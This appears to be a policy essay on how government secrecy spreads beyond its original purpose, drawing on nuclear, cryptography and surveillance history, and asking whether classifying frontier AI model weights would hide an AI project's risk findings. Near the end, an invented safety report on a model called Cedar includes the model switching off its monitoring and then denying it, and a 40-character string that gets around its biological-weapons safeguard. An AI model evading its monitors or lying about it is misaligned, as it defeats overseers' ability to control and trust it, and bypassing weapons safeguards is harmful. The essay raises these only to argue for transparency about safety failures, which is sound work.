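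The records show almost no security reason for any of this. But Haywood's memo departed less from the rules of its time than it would from today's. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that, under the guidelines then in force, officials were supposed to use classification to protect the government's "prestige" as well as national security. Some officials may also have believed that bad publicity would endanger national security by weakening support for the nuclear program. That belief was not absurd in 1947, but it would justify classifying the failures of any agency important to defense. The AEC, meanwhile, publicly maintained that national security was the only proper reason for secrecy.

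In 1951 Truman signed an executive order that limited classification to matters of national security. By then agencies had already begun to classify much less of their human research, and the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments cites a 1955 letter according to which less than 5 percent of the AEC's medical program was classified. But officials still hid some information without classifying it, so the amount of classified work understated how much was kept from the public. In 1951 the Air Force's surgeon general wrote that a report on the effects of radiation was not classified but "should not be given general publicity". Researchers who collected the bones of stillborn infants used a cover story.

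### The accident report in *United States v. Reynolds*

When a military accident involves secret equipment, the same file can contain both a real secret and evidence of a mistake. On October 6, 1948, an engine caught fire on a B-29 bomber that was testing secret electronics, and the plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia. The crash killed six crew members and three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

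Air Force Secretary Thomas Finletter refused to release the accident report. He told the court that the plane had been carrying confidential equipment on a confidential mission, and the Air Force's top lawyer swore that disclosure would seriously hamper national security. They offered to let the widows' side question the three surviving crew members about anything unclassified. The trial judge wanted to read the report in private to check the claim. When the government refused, he treated the Air Force's negligence as established and ruled for the widows. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) without seeing the report, and set the framework judges use when the government claims a military secret. The widows then settled for 75 percent of what the trial judge had awarded.

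In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, learned online that the Air Force had declassified its old accident records, and ordered the file. The file mentioned "secret electronic gear" without details and otherwise described the negligence behind the crash, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Original state secrets case papers not fraud court*. The families went back to court, arguing that officials had lied about what the report contained.

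A federal appeals court declined to reopen the case. Aldisert (2005), in *Herring v. United States*, wrote for the court that the families would need clear evidence of an intentional fraud on the judges, and that they had no case if the officials' sworn statements could reasonably be read as true. The decision depended largely on the word "its" in Finletter's objection to disclosing the plane's mission or "information concerning its operation or performance". The families said that "its" meant the secret electronics, about which the report revealed nothing. The court thought it meant the airplane, and pointed out that the widows' own lawyers had read it that way in the 1950s. The report did discuss the workings of the B-29, so Finletter's statement could be true. The families appealed, and the Supreme Court declined to hear them, as the Justice Department had urged in its *Herring v. United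 States* brief.

The ruling settled whether the officials had committed fraud, but not whether releasing the report would have done any harm. Aldisert noted that the report named the electronics squadron and showed that the mission needed a bomber able to fly at 20,000 feet or more. He thought it nearly impossible to say half a century later what a Soviet spy would have found useful, which is a fair warning against hindsight. But the Soviet Union had built its own copy of the B-29 from American planes that landed on its territory in 1944. A judge who read the report could also have removed the squadron's name and given the widows the account of the engine fire. The Air Force withheld the whole report, including the evidence of its own fault.

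### A secret reading of a public law

Governments have also kept secret what they think a law allows. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks, let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears government requests in secret, for business records and other "tangible things". From 2006 the records had to be relevant to an authorized investigation. In May 2006 the court let the National Security Agency collect daily records of nearly all calls that major telephone companies handled. The records listed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The government argued that all of these records were relevant because analysts needed the whole set to find a terrorist's contacts within it.

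The government first kept the collection secret because a terrorist who knew about it might stop using the telephone. Explaining the legal theory would have revealed the program, so the government classified the theory too. Very few people knew that the government now interpreted the word "relevant" in the public statute to cover their own calls. Congress extended the law in 2010 and 2011 after classified briefings that many members never attended. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew of the program, warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out how their government had interpreted the Patriot Act, but he could not tell them what the interpretation was.

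The public learned in June 2013 that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, when the *Guardian* published a court order leaked by Edward Snowden, an agency contractor. By August the administration had published a detailed defense of its legal reasoning. Judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had been renewing the program for seven years, but none of them wrote an opinion explaining how the Patriot Act authorized it until that month. Judges who expect opponents and higher courts to read their reasoning would probably have written one sooner.

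The security reason for secrecy was stronger here than in the hydrogen bomb case after January 1950, because revealing the legal theory would have come close to revealing the program. It is less clear that the program was worth protecting. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, found no case in which the telephone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Section 215 did not authorize the collection, and Congress ended it that year. Other judges had accepted the government's reading of the law, so the question was arguable, but hardly anyone could argue against that reading while it was secret.

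### Whether these cases are typical

All four cases may be famous because something went wrong, so they don't show how often secrecy spread this way. It could have stayed narrow in nearly all technical programs. Steven Aftergood, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, made a related complaint that Senator Moynihan's history of secrecy skipped over the occasions when public interest groups won secret records by suing or threatening to sue.

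The objection is correct that these cases can't show whether secrecy spreads in most technical programs or in very few. But the selection may also miss cases that are still secret. Haywood's memo stayed secret for 47 years, and the Waycross report for roughly as long. The memo came out only through a presidential inquiry, and the telephone program only because a contractor broke the law to reveal it. Agencies may well have similar papers that nobody has thought to request.

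To measure how often technical secrecy spreads to risks and policy decisions, researchers would have to list secret technical programs regardless of how they turned out, then compare what officials withheld at the start with what they withheld years later. The inquiry into human radiation experiments came closest to this, though it covered only one field. Its staff searched several agencies' files for all such experiments, including those that had never caused a scandal. They found that classified research declined after about 1950, which shows that secrecy can contract after it has spread, at least on paper.

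A few well-documented cases are enough to show that technical secrecy can spread beyond technical matters. They also show that it can spread in several ways, which call for different remedies. Haywood needed only a rule that let staff consider public opinion as a reason for secrecy, so an enforced ban on that reason would have stopped him. For the accident report, a judge could have redacted the secret details. Neither remedy would have worked for the telephone records, because describing the policy to the public would have revealed the secret.

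## Where secrecy stayed narrow or was reversed

In several cases, officials kept secrecy close to its original purpose or pulled it back after it had spread. In 1945, for example, the bomb project that later led to Haywood's 1947 memo published much of its own science.

### The Smyth Report

On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the War Department released a history of the atomic bomb by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist. Truman had approved it, although some officials argued that it would help the Soviets. Bush and Conant wanted such a book because citizens would soon need basic facts to make decisions about atomic energy. Wellerstein (2017) explains in *The Smyth Report* that Groves wanted it because he feared that the roughly 500,000 people who had worked on the project would leak far more if they didn't know what they could discuss. His foreword stated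 that the book contained all the scientific information that was safe to release, and threatened to use the Espionage Act against anyone who disclosed more.

Groves, Smyth and Tolman wrote the rules for the Smyth Report in the spring of 1945. It could include a fact that was already known or fairly obvious, or that had "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs". Most of the nuclear physics stayed in, but the work on bomb design was removed. Groves also cut the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, reasoning that an ordinary scientist would find that work extremely hard to do without special materials. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) says that the finished book has two paragraphs on Hanford, the plutonium plant that used a fifth of the project's resources.

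The cuts went slightly beyond engineering. Smyth had included a critical comment about the choice of Los Alamos, expecting the censors to delete it, and they did. More seriously, the rules that had made the physics public didn't stop officials from trying to hide what the bomb did to people. Eleven days after publication, Groves strongly denied a newspaper story about radiation sickness among Japanese survivors. Wellerstein thinks the reports really did surprise Groves and his colleagues, who had expected blast and fire to kill anyone close enough to fall ill. But they then tried to suppress or play down the reports because they feared that Americans would sympathize with the Japanese and turn against the bomb.

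### Cryptography outside the government

Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA) did most of the advanced American work in cryptography, the study of codes. Then university researchers began to publish powerful encryption methods. The agency had good reason to worry, since foreign governments could use these methods to protect messages it wanted to read.

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers received a letter warning that papers at its coming symposium might violate the law on arms exports. The writer gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The agency's director said the letter was a personal initiative, and a Senate committee agreed. The institute held the symposium anyway, and professors presented some of their graduate students' papers to make sure that the presenters would have their universities' legal backing.

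The next year the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, not to disclose an encryption device he had invented, under threat of two years in prison. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order about an inexpensive voice scrambler. Both orders caused an uproar, and the government lifted them before the end of 1978, according to Mitchel Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*.

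The NSA also tried to influence research funding. In 1980 it told the National Science Foundation that publishing the likely results of two proposed cryptography projects would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the researchers seek NSA funding instead. The foundation kept funding academic cryptography but asked grantees to report anything that might need classification and to delay publishing it for up to 60 days. MIT objected to the wording and negotiated a version it could accept.

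A study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel then proposed voluntary review. Researchers would send their papers to the agency when they sent them to journals, and would be free to ignore its advice. By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through review. The NSA raised concerns about two, and the parties settled both cases. Davida, the group's only dissenter, feared that voluntary review would become compulsory.

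The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reported that the NSA had asked for few changes under its voluntary system for reviewing cryptography papers before publication, and that research seemed to have suffered no lasting harm. A law review article, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, however, judged the system a failure. Both views may be right, because the system let research continue but couldn't stop an author determined to publish what the NSA called a "blockbuster" paper.

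The government kept its controls on encryption products longer. In 1996 it still treated most products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, which required an export license. (A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all.) Software companies were losing foreign sales, and the government moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list later that year and dropped most of the remaining limits in 2000.

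Cryptography was unusually hard to keep secret because mathematicians could do the work without a clearance or special materials. It was also easy to negotiate over. Wallerstein counted only a few dozen researchers in the field, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and pointed out that other sciences were much larger and their risks harder for an agency to judge.

### A directive on fundamental research

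Similar disputes arose in other sciences. Officials had debated since 1976 how to keep American research from helping adversaries. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that heavy secrecy would weaken American technology and eventually harm national security. Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in September 1985. Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* reported that scientists had "fought hard" for it.

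The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) covers fundamental research that the government pays for at universities and laboratories. The directive defines this as research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". The government would leave such results unrestricted as far as possible, and would use classification if national security required control. An official worried about a paper could therefore no longer rely on a warning letter or a vague contract clause, but would have to classify the paper formally, which means meeting a legal standard and taking responsibility for the decision.

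The definition leaves out companies' proprietary research, and it depends on the custom of publishing results. If researchers in a field stopped publishing, their work would gradually cease to count as fundamental, and the directive would no longer protect it.

The directive also allows whatever restrictions a statute imposes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1986, warned that the directive and its cover memo contained a loophole. Congress later moved all satellites, including research satellites, and their related data from the Commerce Department's export rules to stricter ones. COGR, an association of research universities, noted that the directive was still in force. The Pentagon later reaffirmed it in a memo reproduced in the AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. The directive's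 effect is hard to measure because there is no record of the restrictions that officials might otherwise have tried to impose.

### The Energy Department's openness program

In December 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary revealed that the United States had kept a fifth of its nuclear tests secret, including some that released radiation into the environment. She also released information about plutonium production and the amount of mercury used to make weapons. New policies prohibited classifying environmental, safety and health information, almost the reverse of Albert Holland's 1947 proposal to classify documents about health hazards.

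Self-interest was one motive for the Department of Energy's openness program. According to Aftergood (2000), in *Openness and Secrecy at the Department of Energy*, officials thought the department could lose its main missions unless the public trusted it more. Aftergood also doubted that the program would have happened without O'Leary's leadership.

In 1995 the Department of Energy began the first complete review of nuclear secrecy since Tolman's in 1946. More than 80 senior specialists from the Energy and Defense Departments took part, and the public commented at meetings and in writing. The resulting *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) recommended that officials base classification on "explainable judgments of identifiable risk to national security and no other reason".

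The reviewers also considered which secrets the government can keep. A rival's scientists can discover a law of physics for themselves, so secrecy only delays them. They may also find their own way to build a device. But a military plan consists of human decisions that experiments can't reveal, so a government that guards it well can keep it secret indefinitely. The advisers' objections to the hydrogen bomb were also human judgments, which Soviet scientists could not have rediscovered in a laboratory. Secrecy may therefore last longest for the policy disputes that the public most needs to know about.

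According to the Department of Energy's *Annual Report on the Restricted Data Program* (2001), by the end of 2000 the department had fully carried out 45 of the review's 72 technical recommendations for declassification and approved new guidance for another 18. Five were still under discussion and four had been dropped. In fiscal 2000 the department declassified about 1.8 million pages or confirmed that they were unclassified, and classified about 600,000 new ones. It was the seventh year in a row that the first figure exceeded the second. The reviewers also wanted better protection for the most dangerous facts, and in December 2000 officials raised some weapons information from Confidential to Secret.

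By then the program was in political trouble. Allegations of Chinese nuclear espionage in 1998 and 1999 gave critics an opportunity to attack it, although the alleged spying had little to do with declassification. Representative Curt Weldon accused the administration at least four times of leaking a warhead design to *U.S. News & World Report*. Aftergood traced the magazine's picture of the warhead to an artist who had used public information from an environmental group.

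The critics were pointing to a real problem, since other agencies had accidentally released some nuclear secrets in old files. Congress ordered a search in 1998 and extended it to already declassified records in 1999. By its first report under the new rules, the department had examined 52 million pages and found 25 documents containing about 40 pages of nuclear secrets. By 2006 reviewers had checked 204 million pages at a cost of nearly $22 million, or about $3,300 per withdrawn page, according to figures quoted in *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (Aftergood, 2006). That works out to roughly one withdrawn page in every 30,000.

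One page about a bomb's design could be worth far more than $3,300 to a country trying to build a bomb, and a spy who copied it would not tell anyone. But early in the search, the department had compelling evidence of only one case in which a researcher had obtained and used the kind of information it was looking for. That information was about where the United States had deployed nuclear weapons abroad in the early 1950s, not how to make them.

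The History News Network says that O'Leary's successor, Bill Richardson, halted the department's declassification program, but the figures for 2000 suggest that it slowed and lost political support instead. That year officials declassified the amount of plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb, a figure that had appeared in a 1945 Groves memo released to the press. Elsewhere, the retreat from openness was sometimes absurd. The Pentagon blacked out Cold War missile numbers that a defense secretary had published in 1971, then restored them after an appeal in September 2006 (Burr 2006, *How Many and Where Were the Nukes?*).

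### The rules meant to hold secrecy back

Automatic declassification has had by far the largest measured effect. Clinton's 1995 order required agencies to release most historically valuable records after 25 years, whether or not anyone had reviewed them. Agencies could no longer keep an old file secret simply by leaving it alone. Aftergood reported that the order had opened 600 million pages by the end of fiscal 1998. ISOO argued that the risk was small because agencies had released over 300 million pages in the previous 25 years, mostly without reading each page, and it knew of no resulting harm to national security.

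The 1998 search for nuclear secrets made declassification much less automatic. The Federation of American Scientists expected the search to stop all automatic declassification for at least several months, and Clinton extended the deadline by up to three years. In June 2025, the U.S. Code's *Protection against inadvertent release of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* still included a requirement to review records page by page.

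The next large test of the 25-year limit comes at the end of December 2026, when secret records from 2001 reach it, including those written before the September 11 attacks. The 9/11 Commission's own papers come due later because the commission was created in late 2002.

The instruction not to classify in cases of significant doubt is much harder to evaluate. Clinton's order contained it, George W. Bush removed it in 2003 and Obama restored it in 2009. Original classification decisions peaked in 2004, the year after Bush's change, and had fallen by almost two-thirds by fiscal 2011. Although this pattern is consistent with an effective rule, the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq probably account for much of the peak. The instruction also has little effect on the far more numerous employees who copy markings from a guide, because the guide already specifies what is classified.

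Obama's order also required agencies to review their classification guides. More than 2,000 were in use in 2009, and the Federation of American Scientists hoped the review would rewrite the "software" of government secrecy. By 2012 agencies had cut the number of guides by a quarter and removed hundreds of specific items from classification, according to *An Inquiry into the Dynamics of Government Secrecy* (Aftergood, 2013). The removed items are better evidence of reduced secrecy than the number of guides. The Justice Department wrote five new guides, which may have been an improvement if its staff had previously been guessing what to classify.

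The cut in classification guides does not seem to have lasted. The review that ended in 2017 covered more guides than agencies had been using in 2009, though the two counts may have used different methods. ISOO had asked agencies to consult outside experts during the first review, but Aftergood found that they rarely did. The Energy Department's review in the 1990s was more open and produced a list of specific facts that the public could check.

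The appeals panel, ISCAP, often overrules agencies but hears few cases. In 2003 Bush let the intelligence agencies veto its decisions, and Obama later removed that veto. The panel mostly reviews historical documents, and all but one of those it decided on in fiscal 2012 were at least twenty years old. That year it began posting the documents it released, but it did not publish its reasons, so a decision about one file gave other agencies little guidance on similar ones.

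The 2010 Reducing Over-Classification Act required inspectors general to check whether their agencies followed the classification rules, which led to the 2013 Pentagon review. The Act did not require agencies to release any particular number of pages or cancel any classification guides, and no before-and-after measurement shows that they classified less because of it.

### Why some limits held and others failed

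A written boundary helps because staff can point to it when a superior wants more secrecy, but it may cover too little. On January 1, 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission took over the declassification guides based on Tolman's work, along with what the OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports* calls a "carefully conceived" procedure for using them. The guides dealt with technical subjects, and Haywood's memo that April added public opinion and lawsuits as reasons for secrecy.

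Outside opposition works best when the opponents can refuse to cooperate. In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls using a classified method and let investigators recover the key. Virtually all the written comments opposed the proposal, but the government adopted it as a standard in February 1994. Private companies didn't have to use the chip, however, and customers declined to buy it, so the policy became largely irrelevant.

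Opponents of secrecy also need to know what the government is hiding. The cryptographers did, because they had written the disputed papers themselves. In 2008 the Department of Homeland Security classified an entire study of how terrorists could attack the electric grid. The outside experts who had written it for the National Research Council believed that nothing in it needed restriction, and they could contest the decision because they knew the study's contents. The department allowed publication in 2012. Few people outside the government had such knowledge when Truman silenced the hydrogen bomb debate or when the NSA was collecting telephone records.

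An expiry date releases information even if nobody campaigns for it, but the people who set the date can change it. A presidential order created the 25-year rule, and Congress needed only a short amendment to a defense bill to make agencies search the files before releasing them.

A reviewer from outside the agency may defer to it. The CIA published the total intelligence budget for 1997 under pressure from a lawsuit and disclosed the 1998 figure too. When Aftergood sued for the 1999 figure, CIA director George Tenet swore that releasing it would damage national security, partly because year-to-year changes would reveal how the government rated its own spying. A federal court accepted his argument. The appeals panel also turned down Aftergood's 1999 request for the 1988 budget total, which was by then more than ten years old.

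The total intelligence budget became public because the incentives changed. The 9/11 Commission argued in 2004 that publishing the total would help free the intelligence chief from Pentagon control of the money. Congress required disclosure in 2007, over the White House's objections. Intelligence leaders, who had been the main opponents of disclosure, became its most outspoken supporters.

But governments can also reverse a disclosure when it no longer serves their interests. In May 2010 the Obama administration revealed that the United States had 5,113 nuclear warheads in its stockpile, partly to encourage Russia and China to publish their own figures. Neither became noticeably more open, and by early 2013 the current American total was secret again. Disclosure of the intelligence budget was less likely to be reversed, because a statute required it and the agencies had come to want it.

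### Proposals since 2024

In July 2024, Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and John Cornyn, a Republican, introduced the Classification Reform for Transparency Act. According to Unredacted, it would have expanded automatic declassification, narrowed the categories of secrets, and created rewards or penalties to make officials more careful. A task force would have worked on streamlining the system and phasing out the Confidential level. Congress did not pass the bill.

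Four of the five officials who would have chosen the task force's members ran the Defense, State and Justice Departments and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, all of which produce many secrets. Abolishing the Confidential level, as the Public Interest Declassification Board had proposed in 2012, could also lead officials to classify the same papers as Secret instead.

Lauren Harper's proposals for the Knight First Amendment Institute in September 2026 would give Congress a larger role. Under a new statute, a task force led by ISOO would strictly define "damage to the national security". This could improve classification guides, and ISOO is better suited to lead the task force than an agency with secrets to protect. But the definition will still be somewhat vague, because people disagree about what counts as harm to foreign relations.

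Harper also wants financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify, and awards for employees who successfully challenge a marking. The penalties would fall on people with the power to change an agency's habits, but applying them fairly would require auditors to measure overclassification consistently across agencies, which nobody does now. The awards would cost little and give cautious employees a reason to speak up. They might also encourage employees to challenge markings on plainly harmless documents, such as a cafeteria memo, and avoid harder cases, such as a questionable marking on weapons information.

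Under the third proposal, each agency would calculate its annual spending on secrecy and put 10 percent of that amount into declassification. Based on the last government-wide cost estimate, for fiscal 2017, this "declassification tax" would raise about $1.8 billion a year. The search for nuclear secrets cost about nine cents a page, so the tax could pay for billions of pages even if a full review costs many times more. But because agencies would calculate their own bills, they would have a reason to report low costs. More reviewers also would not help much if another agency could still veto the release.

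Harper's fourth proposal would deal with those vetoes by letting the National Archives declassify other agencies' old records in its custody. The Obama administration considered a similar idea in 2009 and rejected it as "a bridge too far", an official told the Federation of American Scientists. Archivists might fail to recognize another agency's secrets, but Congress could reduce that risk by giving agencies a fixed period to object and requiring them to explain each objection.

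Several agencies hope that artificial intelligence will speed up declassification. The Public Interest Declassification Board was following pilot projects in 2025, and the laboratory that briefed it wants to use such tools for FOIA requests as well as old records. The Energy Department had begun testing earlier software for detecting classified text in October 2000, at one of its laboratories. The Board's account of the newer tools gives no error rates.

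Error rates matter a great deal when secrets are rare. In 2016, software tested by Souza and colleagues on State Department cables caught 90 percent of the secrets and wrongly flagged 11 percent of everything else. With the same accuracy, a software search of the 204 million pages for nuclear secrets would have found about 6,000 of the roughly 6,700 sensitive pages and missed 670. It would also have flagged about 22 million harmless pages. Reviewers would have had almost 90 percent less to read, but Congress would have had to accept the 670 missed pages.

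Today's models should do much better than that, and their error rate should be compared with that of human reviewers, who also miss secrets. Agencies could check whether a model has learned officials' excessive caution by running it on records the appeals panel has ordered released and counting how many it would have kept secret. They would still need Congress to decide whether review by a computer satisfies the requirement for page-by-page review.

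## Whether secrecy for model weights would spread through an AI project

The worry that a government AI project would end up hiding its own dangers rests on four premises:

1. A frontier model's weights need strong protection against theft.
2. A government project would protect the weights by classifying them.
3. Classification tends to spread beyond the information that justified it.
4. The causes of that spread would be present in an AI project.

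If all four are true, the project's findings about risk and its policy decisions would probably become secret too, though classification has sometimes stayed narrow. Even without classification, a private company could decline to publish the same findings.

### Guarding a file

The case for guarding weights is strong because anyone who copies them can immediately run a frontier model that cost its developer an enormous sum to train. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organization RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) add that a thief can also adapt the model without further research. The argument doesn't apply to models whose developers have already published the weights.

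An earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defined five levels of security. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 a foreign state that has made the developer a priority target. The security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack the weights. Later work has concentrated on level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) proposes requirements for data centers that would still let researchers work productively, and the think tank IFP has proposed a national sprint to reach that level. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops.

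Much of this work is access control, or limiting who can reach a file. At RAND's level 2, for example, developers keep weights only on servers, not on laptops. A project could follow that rule and still publish every test result.

The size of the weights file makes it easier to protect without restricting what people may say about it. Suppose a model has a trillion weights stored at one byte each, or one terabyte in total, and the project lets only one gigabyte a day leave its computers. Copying the weights out would take about 1,000 days, but staff could send out 10,000 safety reports of 100 kilobytes each in one day. The limit would work without anyone reading the reports. A service with millions of users would need a much higher limit and other defenses, but those defenses would also protect the file without restricting discussion of it.

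Classification restricts information in any form, including what somebody remembers, so how far the secrecy spreads depends heavily on the wording of the classification guide. An entry that reads "model weights: Top Secret" covers the file and anything that reproduces part of it. The entry "information derived from the model: Top Secret" arguably covers every answer the model gives, because the model computes each one from its weights. On that reading, an engineer who recorded the model lying to its operators would have to mark the record Top Secret.

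### Guarding what people know

Training methods are harder to protect than weights because people carry them in their heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some of the most valuable methods are simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Training methods also matter a lot to rivals. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months because of better methods.

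The RAND team consulted 20 experts and described five levels of protection for methods. At level 2, staff share sensitive research only with teams that need it, and whistleblowers have a protected way to report problems. Level 3 adds sensitivity labels, codewords and a separate secrecy agreement for each compartment of information. At level 4, the developer reviews employees' publications and social media posts, restricts their foreign travel and requires them to report certain relationships. At level 5, people need a government clearance or its equivalent to see certain methods, and may have to live on site. A company that reached level 4 would have much of the government's classification system in place, even if none of its information were classified.

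These levels reflect expert judgment, not trials of which measures stop leaks, and the experts disagreed. Most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered advanced physical measures such as shielded rooms essential against foreign states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted the measures were worth the money. A government project would probably hire many of its security managers from the intelligence agencies.

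Still, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought an organization might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. Strict protection for methods alone would make less sense, because stolen weights reveal some of the methods behind them. So the government could guard weights closely without imposing the same secrecy on its researchers. It wouldn't have to classify the weights to guard them, but it probably would, since agencies already have the clearances, guides and secure rooms to do so. Officials could still leave what the model does unclassified.

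### What proposals for a national project would classify

The best-known proposal for heavy secrecy came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. Researchers would hold security clearances and work in rooms built for secret material, with information strictly divided among teams. Aschenbrenner thought that, at the time, protecting training methods was arguably even more important than protecting weights. Under this plan, a safety researcher would need approval to release a finding outside the secure room.

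Also in 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) quotes this recommendation. The Commission asked for long-term contracts and priority access to supplies, but did not say what to classify. A project racing a rival has a reason to hide its progress, which capability tests roughly measure. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies like the Commission's are misdirecting AI policy.

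*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* considers a government that has put all AGI development under its direct control. It warns that a careless or insecure project could do more damage to national security than leaving the work to companies. It recommends board-approved limits on how much authority AI systems get over AI research, with more oversight as they speed that research up. The public could tell whether the project respected those limits only if the project published them and some of its measurements.

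A much broader proposal would classify AI research itself, including work done outside the government. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) models this on the Atomic Energy Act, with researchers releasing sensitive findings only after the government had declassified them. Mark and Scher point out that no terrorist group is known to have built an atomic bomb, and suggest that born-secret rules may have helped. Those rules can't be the whole explanation, since a bomb also needs scarce uranium or plutonium. They also cite a stronger example from 1940, when American scientists withheld a measurement showing that graphite worked well in reactors. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Keeping a single technical fact secret can evidently matter, but this fact was about how to build something, not whether it was safe.

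Other proposals are mainly about ownership. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), Ackerman called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control, and added in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the government should not bail out the companies' owners. But public ownership would not make the companies' risk findings public. If officials also saw the models as weapons, they would have a familiar reason to classify the findings.

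The government can also help protect weights while companies keep running the laboratories. In June 2026, President Trump signed a memo directing agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Agencies could do that without deciding whether anyone may publish a test result.

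### Whether the same pressures would apply

Most causes of expanding secrecy, such as unequal penalties and agency vetoes, have little to do with the technology involved, so an AI project would probably have them too. Two causes could be worse in an AI project. AI agents can write far more documents than people do, so a single default setting on a classified network could mark millions of harmless files as classified. Tests of what a model can do also show what it could do for an army, so officials could often classify the results under the existing category for the capabilities of systems.

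The mosaic argument would be weaker for weights than it was for the coastal radar's blind spot, because the blind spot is a single number and nobody can work out a trillion weights from even a thousand safety reports. Clues about training methods do add up, though. If a project published its computing budget, the date training began and a chart of the model's progress, a rival might guess that the project had found a more efficient method, and perhaps roughly what kind.

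Outsiders also know much more about AI than they knew about hydrogen bombs in 1949. They can test released models, and other developers may rediscover a secret method within weeks. But neither helps much when the public can't use the most dangerous model. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress at the AI company Anthropic looked fairly steady to anyone who saw only its public models, and that the acceleration became clear only after data from its internal models came out.

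### What each kind of information would reveal

Protecting the weights justifies much less secrecy than a government project might impose. Some of the project's other information is dangerous for separate reasons, but those reasons apply to particular details and often no longer hold after some time.

| Information | What protecting the weights justifies | Separate danger from disclosure |
|---|---|---|
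| Weights | Withholding the whole file | Thieves could run the model and remove its safeguards |
| Training methods | Very little | Rivals could build a similar model sooner |
| Security arrangements | Withholding layouts, keys and known gaps | Attackers could use the same details against other systems |
| Capability tests | Nothing, in most cases | A result may contain a working attack or weapon instructions |
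| Safety failures | Withholding unrepaired gaps in weight security | Someone could repeat a failure before staff fix it |
| Risk estimates | Nothing | The evidence may reveal training methods |
| Rules of use | Nothing | Exact alarm thresholds could help people avoid them |
| Legal authority | Nothing | An explanation could expose a secret operation |

The entry on legal authority rarely justifies secrecy about a project the public already knows exists. The telephone records program was different because nobody outside the government was supposed to know about it.

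The entries on capability tests and safety failures justify delayed publication more than permanent secrecy. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software, publishing the details immediately would help criminals. Most of that danger is gone once the software's maker has repaired the flaw and users have had time to install the repair. A classification guide could therefore end the secrecy at that point instead of after 10 or 25 years.

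Suppose a government project has trained a model called Cedar, and its safety office writes a nine-line report. The names and numbers here are invented.

1. *Cedar's weights are on 64 servers in the east hall, and two officers hold the keys.* The project withholds this. It can publish the security level that an outside inspector confirmed.
2. *A new training method cut the cost of training by half.* This would help a rival, so the project withholds the description of the method. Whether to publish the saving is a closer call, because a rival who knows that such a method exists may look for it.
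3. *Cedar broke into 31 of 40 test networks, in one case through an unknown flaw in hospital software.* The project publishes the score now and the flaw after the software's maker has repaired it.
4. *In 6 of 2,000 trials, Cedar switched off its monitoring and then denied having done so.* The project publishes all of this, including the rate of 0.3 percent.
5. *A certain string of 40 characters makes Cedar answer questions about biological weapons.* The project withholds the string but publishes the fact that a way around the safeguard exists, how serious it is and when staff expect to fix it.
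6. *The safety office puts the chance of a catastrophic accident in the first year at 2 to 5 percent.* The project publishes the estimate with as much of the reasoning as possible.
7. *Three of seven reviewers opposed putting Cedar into use, and the director overruled them.* The project publishes the vote and the objections, without names.
8. *The military may use Cedar to propose targets if an officer approves each one.* The project publishes the rule and withholds details of current missions.
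9. *The project's lawyers think existing law permits all of this.* The project publishes their opinion.

To protect the weights, the project has to cut only the line about servers and keys. It cuts the training method, the software flaw, the 40-character string and the mission details for other reasons, and it can publish at least the software flaw once the flaw is fixed.

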